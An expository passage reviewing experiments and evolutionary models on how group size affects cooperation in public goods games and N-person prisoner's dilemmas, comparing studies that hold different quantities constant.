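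But the ratio doesn't fully explain contributions. With R = 2, it is 2.3 in groups of eight and 2.0 in groups of 100, yet the larger groups contributed half as much. Weimann and colleagues prefer to measure the gap between r and 1/g, the lowest r at which contributing benefits the group. They think this gap reflects how obvious it is to players that cooperation pays. The gap is 0.01 both for groups of 100 at r = 0.02 and for groups of 20 at r = 0.06, which contributed 13% and 12%. Of the measures they compared, it fitted their data best in most regressions, when they allowed its effect to weaken as the gap grew. It fits some of the pairs in the table less well. With R = 3.6, the gap halves between groups of 30 and 60, but contributions don't change.

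### Games that people play once

Isaac and colleagues interpret the ratio in terms of signalling. A player may contribute now, hoping others will follow, and in a larger group each of the others has to give less for her to come out ahead. With r = 0.3, a player in a group of four breaks even on one token if the other three give about 0.78 each. In a group of 100, the others need to give only about 0.02 each. The same numbers would also fit a player who cared about other people's earnings.

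A game played only once can separate the two explanations, because no one can follow in a later round. Barcelo and Capraro (2014), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, ran two such games on the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the public goods game, each player had 10 cents and r was 0.5. Players contributed 3.9 cents on average in groups of four and 6.9 cents in groups of forty, and the share who gave everything rose from 31% to 61%. Signalling therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the samples were small (62 and 66 people).

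Their other game was an N-person prisoner's dilemma, in which a cooperator pays 10 cents and the other players share 30 cents equally. The partner in a pair gets all 30 cents, while each of the ten other players in a group of eleven gets 3. Cooperation fell from 41% in pairs to 26% in groups of eleven.

In this game, a cooperator gives up 10 cents and the others gain 30 cents between them at both group sizes. In a public goods game with constant R, the contributor's own loss grows with the group. Here the loss stayed the same, but cooperation still fell in the larger group. People seem less willing to give 3 cents each to ten strangers than 30 cents to one.

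Nosenzo and colleagues describe two experiments from the 1970s, by Marwell and Schmitt and by Bonacich and others, in which larger groups also cooperated less. Both used repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the cost of cooperating and the total benefit to the group didn't depend on group size.

Barcelo and Capraro conclude that the "pure" effect of group size is negative, whereas Isaac and Walker found no pure effect. The two pairs of researchers use "pure" differently. Isaac and Walker kept r constant, so each contribution did more good in the larger group, while Barcelo and Capraro kept the total good from each contribution constant.

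### A benefit with a ceiling

Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect*, tested a public good that stops growing once ten people cooperate. Their 1,195 participants each played once, in a group of one of twelve sizes from 3 to 100. Cooperating cost 10 cents, and each of the first ten cooperators produced 5 cents for everyone in the group, including themselves.

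Cooperation rose by about 1.9 percentage points per extra member up to a group size of 15, then fell by about 0.18 points per extra member up to 100. The rise is the usual result when r is constant. The fall is surprising mainly because it was so slow. A group of 100 needs only ten cooperators, and any others lose 10 cents without helping anyone. Capraro and Barcelo asked no comprehension questions, so some participants may not have understood this. The researchers argue that random answers would have flattened the curve rather than produced it.

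Some field studies have found the same pattern. Barcelo and Capraro mention that among households monitoring the Wolong Nature Reserve in China, each put in the most effort when the group was medium-sized. But people in the field also talk to each other and enforce agreements, so the ceiling on benefits may not be the reason.

What the experimenters kept constant therefore explains most of the disagreement between these studies, but not all of it. At r = 0.75, doubling the group size lowered contributions from 65% to 49% in Nosenzo and colleagues' experiment and raised them from 50% to 70% in Carpenter's. Carpenter reshuffled the groups every round, which may have weakened the reciprocity that helps small groups, but he also had only 13 independent groups in all. Zelmer's 2003 meta-analysis of 27 public goods experiments found weak evidence, significant only at the 10% level, that larger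 groups contributed more.

### From the laboratory to evolutionary models

Isaac and colleagues compared their data with Miller and Andreoni's (1991) evolutionary model, which uses replicator dynamics. In that model, contributions decay along the same path in groups with the same R, whatever their sizes.

Suppose half of a group's members contribute one token each to a pot that is multiplied by R = 3 and split equally, while the rest keep their tokens. Contributors earn 1.5, the others earn 2.5 and the average is 2. If each strategy's share is then multiplied by its earnings relative to the average, the share of contributors falls from 50% to 37.5%. With R = 30, contributors earn 15, the others earn 16, and the share of contributors falls only to 48.4%. Contributors earn 1 token less in both cases, but that difference matters less when everyone earns more. Group size doesn't affect these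 results because each member receives R times the fraction of members who contribute.

Groups of 40 and 100 with R = 30 fit this prediction, but groups of four and ten with R = 3 don't, because the groups of four contributed far more than the groups of ten.

People also look ahead, which players in these models never do. Isaac and colleagues had groups of ten experienced players play 40 or 60 rounds with r = 0.3. Contributions fell from 57.5% to 6.8% over 40 rounds, and from 51% to 19.2% over 60. At the same round, people contributed more when more rounds remained. A model in which players only copy past success can't produce this, because the number of rounds left doesn't affect what they copy. The evidence is thin, with only two groups playing 40 rounds and one playing 60.

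In Guo and colleagues' hypergraph model, evolution favours cooperation when the ratio of others' gain to a player's loss exceeds the player's number of partners. At constant r, the ratio and the number of partners grow in the same proportion as groups get larger, so group size makes no difference. People don't seem to compare the two. Many simply give more when the ratio is higher, which would explain why larger groups do better in the laboratory at a constant low r.

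That makes it risky to treat the experiments as support for models in which larger groups cooperate at a lower r. Barcelo and Capraro cite Szolnoki and Perc's square-grid simulations as predicting a positive effect of group size. But in those simulations large groups do better because players earn from a wide area and copy their neighbours, whereas Barcelo and Capraro's participants played once and had nobody to copy.

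In all the experiments described here, each person belonged to a single group. The experiments therefore can't test the models' network effects, which come from people who belong to several groups or copy someone from another group. Contributions in the laboratory do depend on group size, though, which supports Sadekar and colleagues' choice to let players act differently in groups of different sizes. A review by Battiston, Capraro and colleagues (2025), *Higher-order interactions shape collective human behaviour*, presents behavioural experiments as one of the new directions that higher-order networks open up.

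Experimenters would struggle to test the models' definition of success. To distinguish a 1.1% chance of taking over from the 1% benchmark, they would need roughly 40,000 populations of 100 people, each playing until only one strategy was left. They could more easily check whether cooperation rises or falls. With groups of four and R = 3, Guo and colleagues' rule predicts that cooperation in a large population spreads if everyone belongs to two groups, where the threshold for R is 2.67, and declines if everyone belongs to six, where it is 3.43. The prediction assumes that people copy their more successful groupmates, and the evidence that they do is mixed.
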